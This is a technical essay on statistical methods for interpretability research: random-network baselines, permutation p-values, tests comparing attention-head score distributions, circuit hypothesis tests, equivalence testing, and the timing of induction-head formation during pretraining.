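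Some researchers simulate random behaviour without building any networks. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) used a simulation to set how much attention to the correct earlier token counts as more than luck. This threshold depends on the length of the context, because a head with only four tokens to attend to gives each of them a quarter of its attention on average. The study drew random divisions of attention and set the threshold at the 1% level, which came to 0.72 for a context of 4 tokens, 0.35 for 8 and 0.16 for 16. Models trained on contexts this short did not reach the threshold, so the study concluded that such contexts do not promote induction heads. The simulation takes almost no compute, but it treats every possible division of attention as equally likely, which may not be true of an untrained transformer.

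### Why the formula adds 1

If training had made no difference to the score, the trained model's score and the B random scores would be B + 1 draws from the same distribution, and each would have a 1/(B + 1) chance of being the largest. The chance that at most b random scores reach the trained model's score would be (b + 1)/(B + 1), which is the formula for p. The added 1 therefore counts the trained model itself. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) makes the same point about tests that shuffle the data, where the p-value is a proportion if the original data count as one of the random draws.

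The number of random models therefore limits how small p can be. With 20 random models, a trained model that beats them all gets 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100, the limit is 1/101, or about 0.0099. With Balogh's single random model, it is 1/2, however large the gap between the two models.

It may seem more natural to use b/B, the share of random models that did at least as well. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this produces too many false positives. If researchers call a result significant when b/B ≤ α, the rate of false positives is

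(⌊αB⌋ + 1) / (B + 1)

where ⌊αB⌋ is αB rounded down. For B = 20 and α = 0.05 this gives 2/21, or 9.5%, almost twice the intended rate. The share b/B is a good estimate of how often random models do as well as the trained one, but it ignores the uncertainty of an estimate from so few models.

The error grows with the number of tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes, each tested with 1,000 random shuffles of the data. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero, which remains significant after any correction for multiple tests. Similarly, if a researcher compared each of the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2 XL with its own 100 random scores, about 12 would get a p-value of zero by chance even if no head differed from random.

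With the added 1, the rate of false positives is correct for any B. A small B only makes a real effect harder to detect, or impossible when there are many tests. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For the 12 layers of BERT's smaller version, it requires p ≤ 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random models, and for 144 heads it takes 2,879. Creating this many models need not take much compute, because several kinds of random model require no training and only a single pass over the inputs. But the researcher also has to repeat the analysis on each model, which can take far more compute if it involves training an SAE.

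### Probes that beat guessing but not random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, using 100 randomly reinitialised copies of the model for each. In the first task, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews, then trained a linear probe on every layer to tell positive sentences from negative ones. They did the same for the random copies. The probes on all layers of the pretrained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the probes on random models.

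The likely reason is that an average over tokens preserves information about the words in the sentence, such as "awful", which a probe can use even in an untrained network. Pretraining may still teach BERT something about sentiment. The pretrained model's advantage over the random ones grew in the later layers, and the test could easily miss a small advantage because an accuracy measured on 1,000 sentences has a standard error of more than one percentage point.

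In the second experiment, the probes predicted the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, and only these layers did significantly better than the random models. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the token vectors and remains after a pass through random layers. Comparing the trained model with random ones, rather than with guessing, excludes this information and measures only what training adds. The paper suggests trying a task that a linear probe cannot solve from the token vectors alone. The word-sense distinctions that Zhang and colleagues used might qualify.

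The third experiment concerns a well-known claim about geography. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places through Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and tried to read each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. They used ridge regression, which finds the matrix W that minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where each row of A holds the activations for one name and the same row of Y holds the place's coordinates. The second term keeps the entries of W small, so that the probe doesn't fit accidents of the training examples. The score is R², the share of variance in the coordinates that the probe explains for new places. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average location. Gurnee and Tegmark took high scores as evidence that the models represent space.

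The salmon paper repeated the experiment on Pythia-160M, with activations averaged over the tokens of each name. Its random models kept the trained embeddings but had random transformer blocks. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 by the last random block. The trained blocks did only slightly better than the random ones, but by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

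A small difference can be that many standard deviations only if the random models hardly vary. If the trained blocks had gained 0.05, for instance, the standard deviation would have been 0.002. The result is therefore very unlikely to be luck, but it isn't very informative about how much the blocks contribute. The p-value is even less informative, because with 100 random models it can't go below 0.0099.

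The random blocks are also a weak baseline, because they lose some of the information in the embeddings. Blocks that passed the embeddings on unchanged would score 0.45, higher than the random blocks, without computing anything about geography. The paper concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond what the embeddings contain. To support that conclusion, the trained blocks should also score above 0.45.

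Part of the embeddings' score may come from spelling. An average of token vectors records which fragments a name contains, and fragments such as "San" or "shire" already suggest a region. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this on the Llama-2 results by predicting locations from short strings in the names, without a language model. For places in the world and in the United States, spelling accounted for half to two-thirds of the probes' R². The probes closed 63 to 77% of the gap between the spelling baseline's R² and a perfect score, so most of that gap did reflect knowledge beyond spelling. For places within New York City, where the 7-billion-parameter model's R² was only 0.22, the scores couldn't show whether the probes were reading a map of the city or clues in the names. A random baseline with trained embeddings can't distinguish these either, because its embeddings carry both the spelling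 and any geography learned in pretraining.

### Comparing all the heads at once

A study of attention heads produces a list of scores for each model. The researcher could reduce each list to one number, such as its average, but might also want to know whether the trained and random models' lists differ in any way. Three measures of such differences are common.

The comparison starts from the cumulative curve of each model's head scores. Let F(t) be the share of heads in the random model that score t or less, and G(t) the same share for the trained model. Both curves rise from 0 to 1, and if the trained heads tend to score higher, G rises at higher values of t.

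**Kolmogorov–Smirnov.** The statistic is the largest vertical gap between the curves:

D = maxₜ |F(t) − G(t)|

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test responds to any difference between two distributions of scores, whether in the typical score, the spread or the shape. For continuous scores, the distribution of its statistic, D, under chance doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed, so one table of thresholds works for all scores. D is the largest gap between the shares of heads at or below the same score in the two distributions, so it doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If 5% of heads have moved above the range of all the others, D is 0.05 whether they have moved by a little or a lot.

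The **Mann–Whitney test**, also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, compares every trained head with every random head and computes the share of pairs in which the trained head scores higher. If training made no difference, this share should be close to one half. The test is good at detecting a modest increase across most heads, but it can miss a change in which some heads rise and others fall. For example, if half the trained heads score above every random head and the other half score below, the share is exactly one half, even though the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is also one half and very significant. *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* adds that a difference in spread can produce a small p-value even when the means and medians are equal, so a significant result doesn't always mean that the typical trained head scores higher.

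The test's p-value also depends on which groups the researcher compares. Balogh picked the four heads for their high ratios, so they were bound to rank above the other 140 in the same model. Balogh's test of this ranking gave p below 10⁻⁷, which is consistent with the chance of picking the top four of 144 heads at random (about 1 in 17 million, or 6 × 10⁻⁸). This p-value doesn't measure whether random weights could produce similar heads.

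**Wasserstein distance.** This is the average distance that scores must move to turn one list into the other. *Multiple testing for outlier detection in functional data* (2017) describes it as a transport cost. For two models with n heads each, one sorts both lists and averages the differences between scores of equal rank:

W = (1/n) Σᵢ |x₍ᵢ₎ − y₍ᵢ₎|

*On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (2015) relates comparing the heights of the curves at each score, as D does, to comparing the scores at each rank, as W does. A few heads with much higher scores therefore affect W more than D. But W is measured in the units of the score, so it has no universal threshold, and the same value can result from a large change in a few heads or a small change in all of them.

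*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) applied W to 12 head scores in 14 models, including some base models and their fine-tuned versions. It used W to describe how similar two models are, not as a significance test. On one score, the share of attention that goes to the first token, models from the same family were usually close together, but Qwen2.5-14B's scores were more like those of the Llama models.

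### Six heads out of 144

An invented example shows how differently these measures can behave. Suppose a random model has 144 heads with scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.06. In the first trained model, 6 heads have specialised and score 0.75, and the other 138 still score like random heads. In the second, no head has specialised, but training has doubled every score by making the weights larger.

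For two lists of 144, the 5% threshold of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is approximately

1.358 × √((144 + 144) / (144 × 144)) = 0.16

| Measure | Six heads specialise | Every score doubles | Needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Mann–Whitney share | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.03 | 0.03 | about 0.004 |
| Highest score | 0.75 | 0.12 | about 0.06 |

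In the first model, the six heads produce a gap of 6/144, or 0.04, between the curves. This is well below the threshold of 0.16, and even below the gap of about 0.10 that two lists of this length typically show by chance. The test therefore misses the circuit, and would do so even if the six heads had perfect scores. At least 24 heads would have to specialise for the gap to exceed the threshold. The Mann–Whitney test also misses the circuit, because 138 of the 144 trained heads score higher than random heads in only half of their comparisons.

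Both tests give a clearly significant result for the second model, although that model contains no circuit. A researcher who relied on them would draw the wrong conclusion about both models. The Wasserstein distance is significant for both models, but it is 0.03 whether six heads each moved by 0.72 or 144 heads moved by 0.03 on average.

The first failure is general. Huang (2020), in *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem*, studied samples in which a small fraction ε has shifted upwards and the rest is unchanged. Huang proves that, as the sample size n grows, both tests lose all power if ε shrinks faster than 1/√n. For 144 heads, 1/√n is 1/12, or 12 heads. The theorem concerns large samples, so 12 is only a rough guide, but a circuit of six heads is well below it. Circuits typically use a small part of a network, so many real ones will also fall below this threshold.

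### Testing the maximum and the upper tail

Researchers who expect a few heads with very high scores can test for them directly, most simply by using the network's highest score as the test statistic. They score all 144 heads in each of B random networks, keep the maximum from each, and compare the trained network's maximum with these B maxima using the usual formula. In the example, no random head scores above 0.06, so no random maximum comes near 0.75. With 100 random networks, p is 1/101, or about 0.0099, and the test detects the six heads that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test missed.

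Using the maximum also corrects for testing many heads. Brain imaging researchers, who test thousands of locations at once, have long used it this way, and *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on mapping nerve fibres, explains the logic. A study makes at least one false discovery exactly when its highest score passes the threshold by chance. So a threshold that only 5% of random maxima pass limits the risk of any false discovery to 5%, however many locations there are. The method also works when the locations are related, because each maximum comes from a complete image.

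For attention heads, each maximum is the highest score of any head in one complete random network. With 100 random networks, a trained head passes at the 5% level if at most four of the maxima equal or exceed its score, and the researcher can name every head that passes. A Bonferroni correction for 144 heads would need thousands of random networks to do the same.

A test on the highest head score has less power when random networks occasionally contain one head that scores high by chance. Suppose the six highest-scoring heads in a trained model all score 0.30, and 10 of 100 random networks have a single head that reaches this level. The p-value is then 11/101, or 0.11. No random network has six such heads, so a test on the sixth-highest score gives 1/101, or 0.01. Counting the heads above a fixed score would work equally well. The researcher has to choose the rank or cut-off before looking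 at the trained model, or repeat the same search for the best choice in every random network.

Huang describes two tests that don't need such a choice. The tail-run test ranks the heads of both networks together and counts how many trained heads come before the first random one. In the example there are six. If the order were random, the chance of a run of at least six would be

(144 × 143 × 142 × 141 × 140 × 139) / (288 × 287 × 286 × 285 × 284 × 283) = 0.015

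so the test detects the circuit with just one random network. A run of four, the number of heads that Balogh first found, would give 0.061 and narrowly fail. These figures treat the heads of a network as independent samples, however, which they may not be.

The other test is higher criticism. It uses the same gap between the curves as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but divides it by the amount of random variation to expect at that point:

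HC = maxₜ √(mn/(m + n)) × (F(t) − G(t)) / √(H(t)(1 − H(t)))

Here m and n are the numbers of heads in the two lists, and H is the cumulative curve of both lists together. Near the top of the range, H is close to 1, so the denominator is small and the same gap contributes more. The six heads' gap of 0.04 contributes 2.5 at the top but would contribute only 0.7 in the middle. Huang proves that in large samples from a standard family of distributions, higher criticism can detect a shift in a small fraction of the values about as soon as any test could, including one designed with the distributions known in advance.

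The method comes from an idea of the statistician John Tukey. If one runs 144 tests at the 5% level, about 7 should be significant by chance, so a much larger number is evidence that some effects are real, even if nobody can tell which. Donoho and Jin developed this idea in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* to detect effects that are too rare to change the bulk of the results and too weak to stand out among the most extreme ones. A test on the maximum would also miss these effects. In a language model, this would mean a function spread over perhaps a dozen heads, each only a little better at it than the best random heads.

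Any of these statistics can serve as the score T in the four-step test, with no need for a table of thresholds. If the statistic compares two lists, the researcher first pools the heads of some random networks as a reference, then computes the statistic against this pool for the trained network and for each of B further random networks. The resulting p-value comes from comparing whole networks, so it remains valid when heads within a network are related.

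None of this corrects the second failure. In the model where every score doubled, the highest score is 0.12, twice the random maximum, so a test on the maximum would also show an effect. The solution is to compare against random models whose weights are as large as the trained model's, like some of the variants Heap and colleagues built.

Another option is to divide each head's score by the average for its layer, as *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* did for many of its measures. It found that raw scores can vary greatly between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the same value could be the highest in the first layer and the lowest in the last. Doubling every score leaves these ratios unchanged. But dividing by the layer average can hide a circuit if its heads are concentrated in one layer. If the six specialised heads are in six different layers of 12 heads, each scores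 about 8 times its layer's average, while the best random heads reach about 2. If all six are in one layer, they raise that layer's average to 0.39, and their ratio falls to 1.9.

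## What can such a test not establish?

A small p-value from these tests means that random networks rarely score as high as the trained one. Claims about the stages of training usually go further. Researchers need additional evidence to show that pretraining in general produces a component, that the component belongs to a circuit for one particular task, or that fine-tuning left it unchanged.

### One trained network is one observation

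The heads of a network develop together from the same data and random seed, so their scores are related. If ρ is the correlation between the scores of two heads from the same network, the average over n heads varies between networks as much as an average over n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent heads would. For 144 heads and a correlation of just 0.05, that is about 18 heads. A test that treats five networks with 144 heads each as 720 independent observations will therefore produce p-values that are far too small.

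The remedy is again to compare whole networks, using one number for each, such as the score of its best head. Suppose a researcher has five networks from separate pretraining runs and five random ones. An exact permutation test pools the ten scores and considers every way of labelling five of them "trained". There are

10! / (5! × 5!) = 252

such arrangements, all equally likely if pretraining makes no difference. If every trained network scores higher than every random one, only the actual arrangement is this extreme, so the one-sided p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004. With three networks of each kind there are 20 arrangements, and p can't go below 0.05.

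Comparing each trained network with its own step-0 weights removes differences between seeds, but the test can then swap labels only within pairs. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.031 for a one-sided test and 0.0625 for a two-sided one. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) compared pretrained and random networks over five seeds and note that this is too few for a rank test to reach conventional significance.

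Most studies examine only one trained network. Comparing it with many random networks can still give a small p-value, but the claim covers only the trained one. A second pretraining run might not produce the component. Researchers can check this for Pythia, which includes runs with several seeds, but most large models have only one run to study.

The spread of results across seeds also depends on what the seeds change. Jeon and colleagues studied networks that other groups had pretrained on EEG (electrical recordings of the brain). Their seeds changed the fine-tuning run and, for some datasets, which people were in the training and test groups, so the spread doesn't show how much a second pretraining run would differ. When they froze a pretrained network and kept the same data split, every run gave exactly the same score, so they reported it without an error bar.

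### Random networks vary too

Jeon and colleagues also measured how much probe scores vary between random networks. For six architectures and three datasets, they created two random copies of each network and trained a probe on the frozen activations of each copy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two copies' scores differed by 0.030 on average. The largest difference was 0.115, for LaBraM on a dataset of people with and without Alzheimer's disease, where one copy scored 0.857 and the other 0.741. The pretrained LaBraM scored about 0.81 on the same data, so pretraining seems to have either hurt or helped, depending on which random copy is used for comparison.

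If random scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, two of them differ by 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ, on average. A mean difference of 0.030 therefore suggests a σ of about 0.027, and the average of ten random copies would have a standard error of about 0.008. These figures are a rough guide because the spread varies between networks and datasets, so a researcher should measure it each time. A p-value calculated from many random models already accounts for the spread in their scores.

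The same problem affects comparisons after fine-tuning. With one seed, pretraining seemed to lower LaBraM's score on one dataset by 0.060. Over five seeds, it raised the score by 0.059 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.075, so the average isn't clearly different from zero.

### Choosing among many heads, layers and tasks

A researcher who tries many heads or layers and reports the best one will overestimate its score, because the highest score is partly luck. Jeon and colleagues measured this effect by probing every layer of their networks and choosing one by its score on either the test data or separate validation data. Choosing on the test data raised the reported score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. It also reversed the conclusion in 9 of 36 cases, where the intermediate layer chosen on test data scored better than the output layer but the one chosen on validation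 data scored worse.

Selecting heads by their scores in one model can produce what looks like an effect of training in a comparison of base and fine-tuned models. Suppose a researcher picks the ten best heads in the base model and then measures the same heads in the fine-tuned model. The base scores are likely to be too high, because they are partly due to luck and were used to pick the heads. The fine-tuned scores weren't used in the selection, so they don't have this bias, and the heads will seem to have weakened even if fine-tuning did nothing. Picking the heads in the fine-tuned model instead makes them seem to have strengthened. To avoid this, the researcher can choose heads on one set of prompts and measure them in both models on another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* did something similar for circuits, using 1,000 examples per task to find them and 200 others to test them.

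Using separate data doesn't remove the need to correct for the number of tests. After full fine-tuning, pretrained networks had a higher average score than randomly initialised ones in 23 of the 30 comparisons by Jeon and colleagues. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only nine comparisons, two of which favoured the randomly initialised networks. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, five remained significant.

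This correction sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα / m

The k smallest p-values then count as significant. With 144 heads and α = 0.05, ten heads pass if the tenth-smallest p-value is at most 0.0035, whereas Bonferroni would require each of the ten p-values to be at most 0.00035. The correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of discoveries that are false, while Bonferroni limits the chance of making even one false discovery. It therefore suits a search for candidate heads to test again, but a claim about one named head needs Bonferroni's stricter limit.

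### From "not random" to "a circuit for this task"

A circuit can easily beat random networks without being the mechanism that the model uses for a task. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, list three properties that an ideal circuit should have and propose a test for each:

- **Preservation.** The circuit should perform the task as well as the whole model. On a random input, each should therefore have about an even chance of scoring higher than the other.
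- **Localisation.** Without the circuit, the rest of the model should no longer be able to do the task. Its scores on individual inputs should then be statistically independent of the whole model's scores.
- **Minimality.** The circuit should contain no unnecessary connections. The test removes each connection in turn and compares the effect with that of removing a connection from a random path added to the circuit. Because the random path is presumably useless, a real connection should matter more.

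The tests covered six circuits. Programmers had built two of them into small transformers by hand, so the correct answer was known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. Two of those four, an induction circuit and a circuit that completes variable names in program documentation, were in small models. The other two were in GPT-2 small, where one handles the John and Mary task and the other completes phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

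| Circuit | Preservation | Localisation | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Variable names | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| John and Mary | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two GPT-2 circuits failed every test, but they are far from random. Shi and colleagues compared them with 100 random circuits from the same model, and the two circuits matched the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. However, about half of the connections in the later-year circuit, and a fifth of those in the John and Mary circuit, could be removed without making the match noticeably worse.

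A random comparison set of attention heads should match the chosen heads in as many irrelevant properties as possible. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied visual heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. Other researchers had found such heads by scoring how strongly each head attends to the relevant part of an image. Kadir and Sonntag varied the scoring method in 12 ways and each time took the 100 highest-scoring heads, about 9% of all heads. For each set, they drew random sets with the same number of heads in every layer, and other sets that matched the chosen heads in how much they attend to images.

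They then ran two causal tests on all these sets. In the first, they blocked the heads from attending to the image and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell, minus any fall when the image was unrelated to the question. Two sets stood out, with net falls of 0.116 and 0.126. Both were chosen by how much the words in requests such as "Find the truck" attend to the image. For 250 random sets matched by layer, the net fall averaged about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.007. The effect remained when the comparison sets were matched for attention to images, and blocking the 100 heads that attend most to images made no difference. Some of the 12 methods found heads that attended to the image just as strongly but that the model did not need.

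In the second test, Kadir and Sonntag forced the heads to attend to one of four pictures and measured whether the answer followed. No chosen set did significantly better than random sets from the same layers. The set with the strongest effect in the first test scored 0.148, compared with an average of 0.147 for its random sets. Individual random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparing a chosen set with just one of them, as two earlier studies did, could have made it look much better or much worse than random. A trial with a weaker intervention suggested that some of the chosen sets steer the model better than random ones, so the negative result may hold only for strong interventions.

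As with random networks, the number of random sets has to be large enough for the multiple-comparison correction. Kadir and Sonntag used Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest of 12 p-values by 12, the next by 11 and so on. The smallest possible p-value after correction is 0.048 with 250 random sets but 0.57 with 20, so no effect could have been significant with 20.

### Two pathways, one behaviour

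Even if a circuit performs a task as well as the whole model and contains nothing unnecessary, it may be only one of several such circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A model receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two components each copy it, so A = X and B = X. The output is 1 if A or B is 1, so it always equals X.

To find the circuit, a researcher keeps some components and sets the others to 0. Keeping only component A gives the correct output for every input, and so does keeping only component B. Both circuits are as small as possible, and swapping A and B leaves the model unchanged, so preferring simpler explanations doesn't help to choose between them. Removing one component at a time is also misleading, because the output stays correct when either is removed, so neither seems to matter.

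If a model contains two circuits that both match it, a search that finds only one can lead to the wrong conclusion about when the circuit formed. Suppose pretraining produced circuit A and fine-tuning later added circuit B. Finding only A would suggest that the circuit dates from pretraining, and finding only B would suggest that fine-tuning built it. Both circuits would match the model perfectly, and a comparison with random networks would not reveal the problem, because random networks may well have neither.

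A researcher can distinguish the candidates by intervening so that A and B differ. The next table shows what each circuit predicts when X is 0 and the researcher forces one component to 1.

| What the circuit keeps | Normal input | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both components matches the model in every column. Forcing A to 1 is a form of activation patching, since A would be 1 on the other input. The paper proves that if some explanation fits the model exactly, adding interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit.

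The right interventions are obvious in this example. In a large network, redundant pathways may be active only in some contexts, and there is no general method for finding interventions that separate them. The paper therefore recommends reporting every circuit that fits the evidence, not just the one the search returned.

### No significant difference is not sameness

A test that finds no significant difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version does not establish that a component formed in pretraining and stayed the same in fine-tuning, although researchers often conclude this. The test may have had too little data to detect a difference. With one base and one fine-tuned model, for example, a permutation test of their scores has only two arrangements, so it can never find a significant difference.

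In an equivalence test, the researcher first sets a margin δ, the largest change that would still count as "the same". The null hypothesis is that the true change is larger than δ in either direction, rather than that there is no change, and the researcher looks for evidence against it. At the 5% level, the researcher may claim equivalence if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each limit.

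Suppose fine-tuning lowers a head's score by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between training runs, and the margin is 0.05.

| Number of runs | 95% interval for the change | Significant difference? | 90% interval | Equivalent within 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.082 to 0.042 | No | −0.068 to 0.028 | No |
| 20 | −0.043 to 0.003 | No | −0.039 to −0.001 | Yes |

Neither experiment shows a significant difference, but only the second supports the claim that the head stayed about the same. With five runs, the first experiment's data are also compatible with a drop of more than 0.06.

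The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards they could always pick one wide enough to make the models count as equivalent. A sensible choice could be the smallest change in the score that noticeably affects the model's answers. The margin must also apply to the right quantity. In the earlier example with 144 heads, six specialised heads changed the Wasserstein distance by 0.03, so with a margin of 0.05 on that distance, the models with and without the circuit would count as equivalent.

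The preservation test by Shi and colleagues uses a margin too. A circuit is good enough if its chance of scoring higher than the whole model is between 40 and 60%. But the test assumes that this is true unless the data contradict it. A bad circuit could therefore pass because it was tested on too few inputs, and Shi and colleagues say that they did not study how often this happens. If the test started from the opposite assumption, a circuit would need at least 68 inputs to pass, even if it scored higher on exactly half of them. A pass also wouldn't mean that the circuit and the model perform almost equally well on each input, because a circuit that is much better on half the inputs and much worse on the other half also has a 50% chance of scoring higher.

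### Do causal tests answer these objections?

Researchers who work with ablation and patching could reply that their methods deal with much of this. On this view, if removing a circuit ruins the model's performance on a task, the circuit can't be an accident of the scoring method. A random network cannot do the task, so it hardly seems necessary as a baseline.

The first part of this reply is largely correct. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared ablating each circuit, made up of attention heads and MLP layers, with ablating an equally large random set of other components of the same types. For five of six tasks, removing the circuit did clearly more damage, so the number of components removed does not fully explain the effect.

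But the study also found that removing one task's circuit damaged performance on other tasks. With one method of finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP layers. With the first method, two tasks' circuits shared 56% of their combined components on average. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23%. To show that fine-tuning built a circuit for a particular task, a researcher therefore needs other tasks' circuits as controls, as well as random ones.

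Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but the neurons varied from one example to the next. Those that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of any single example's circuit. These shared neurons were important for the task, but they hardly describe how the model solves it in general.

Causal tests also need random networks as a baseline. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined a method that tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. For the John and Mary task, the algorithm determines the order of the names and then uses it to pick the answer. The researcher trains an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges a layer's activations so that one part stands for the order of the names. They then replace this part with its value from another sentence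 and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Researchers normally use a linear map. Sutter and colleagues tried more flexible, non-linear maps and reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. They also prove that if there is no limit on the map, any network that solves a task can match any algorithm for it, under fairly weak assumptions. The most important assumption is that every layer preserves all information about the input. Their result resembles that of Zhong and Andreas, who made random transformers solve tasks by training only the embeddings and the output matrix. In both cases, much of the result comes from training outside the random layers.

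A flexible map could badly distort a study of when a circuit forms. Pythia-410M starts to learn the John and Mary task at around step 3,000. With an eight-layer non-linear map, accuracy was almost perfect at every checkpoint, including step 0, which would suggest that the circuit existed before training. With a linear map, accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. On random networks, the flexible maps also failed when the test sentences contained names missing from the maps' training data. A causal test can therefore provide evidence about training only if the researcher limits the map's flexibility, applies the same method to random networks and tests the map on new examples.

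A successful intervention also does not establish what a component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) compares ablation with experiments on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one region of a finch's brain immediately disrupts its singing, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect reflects the disturbance to other regions as well as the function of the silenced one. In language models, backup components likewise partly compensate for a removed attention head, by an amount that depends on the input. The same head could therefore appear more important in one model than in another only because the second model has stronger backups.

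Hu and colleagues recommend stating which operation a component is supposed to perform and predicting what an intervention should change and what it should leave unchanged. For an induction head, one could replace the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. The head should then raise the logit of the replacement token, and removing the head should have little effect on predictions for text without repetition.

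## When do specialised components appear during pretraining?

Comparing a random model with a base model can show that a component formed during pretraining, but not when, and pretraining may span trillions of tokens. Running the same analysis on a series of checkpoints produces a curve that shows roughly when the component appeared and what appeared before and after it. Researchers can also relate the component to the text the model had seen by then.

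### Dating the first heads

Induction heads are the best-known example of a component whose appearance has been dated. Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that these heads appear abruptly and early in pretraining in models of any size with at least two layers. At about the same time, the training loss curve shows a bump, and the model suddenly gets much better at using earlier context. Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change and argued that induction heads were the main cause of the improvement.

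Tigges and colleagues also studied when the components of whole circuits appear. In Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they searched for a task's circuit at every checkpoint, scored each attention head in it for a known function, and added up the scores. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Immediately afterwards, the models learned the later-year task, which relies on these heads. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name in the John and Mary task, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, while the models were improving at that task or just before.

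Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn any sooner. On the John and Mary task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at about the same rate as the one with 160 million. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the heads may limit how soon a model learns the task, since the heads also appear no earlier in larger models.

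A head's score can also fall while the model keeps the ability. Successor heads, which for example raise the logit of "Friday" after "Thursday", help models choose later years. Their total score eventually declined, but the models stayed just as good at choosing them. Fewer heads may have performed the function, each with a larger effect on the answer. The total score alone can't show whether this happened or the heads weakened in general.

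### What sets the date

All Pythia models process the same number of tokens per update, so their specialised components might appear at similar points because the models share a training recipe. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* tested this by training two-layer models with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences and the sequence length from 4 to 2,048 tokens. For each model, it plotted the best head's prefix-matching score over training, fitted three straight lines to the curve, and took the first bend as the point where induction heads begin to form.

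The final analysis covered 35 models, including larger GPT-2-style models and six from the Pythia family. Their dates closely followed the formula

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where U is the number of updates before induction heads begin to form, B the number of sequences per batch and C the number of tokens per sequence. The number of parameters, from 50 million to 7 billion, made no significant difference. The predicted and observed dates had a correlation of 0.986, and three random seeds gave similar dates for each of six recipes.

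Each update processes B × C tokens, so the date in tokens is

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Doubling the batch size therefore makes the heads form earlier if training is measured in updates (23% fewer) but later if it is measured in tokens (55% more).

Each Pythia training batch contains 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. With these settings, the formula gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues give a later point in training, but the two results are compatible because the formula predicts the start of the rise and Pythia has no checkpoints between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens.

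The formula leaves out the models with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, in which no head passed the simulated threshold for attention that could arise by chance.

Models that formed induction heads earlier were not always better. With contexts of 1,024 tokens, a batch size of 64 gave the lowest loss on held-out text, although larger batches produced induction heads after fewer updates.

### Do separate runs agree?

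In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) followed nine training runs of Pythia-14M, each with a different random seed, through all 154 checkpoints. They studied how the model distinguishes the senses of a word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They scored each attention head by its attention from "lamb" to the word that shows which sense is meant.

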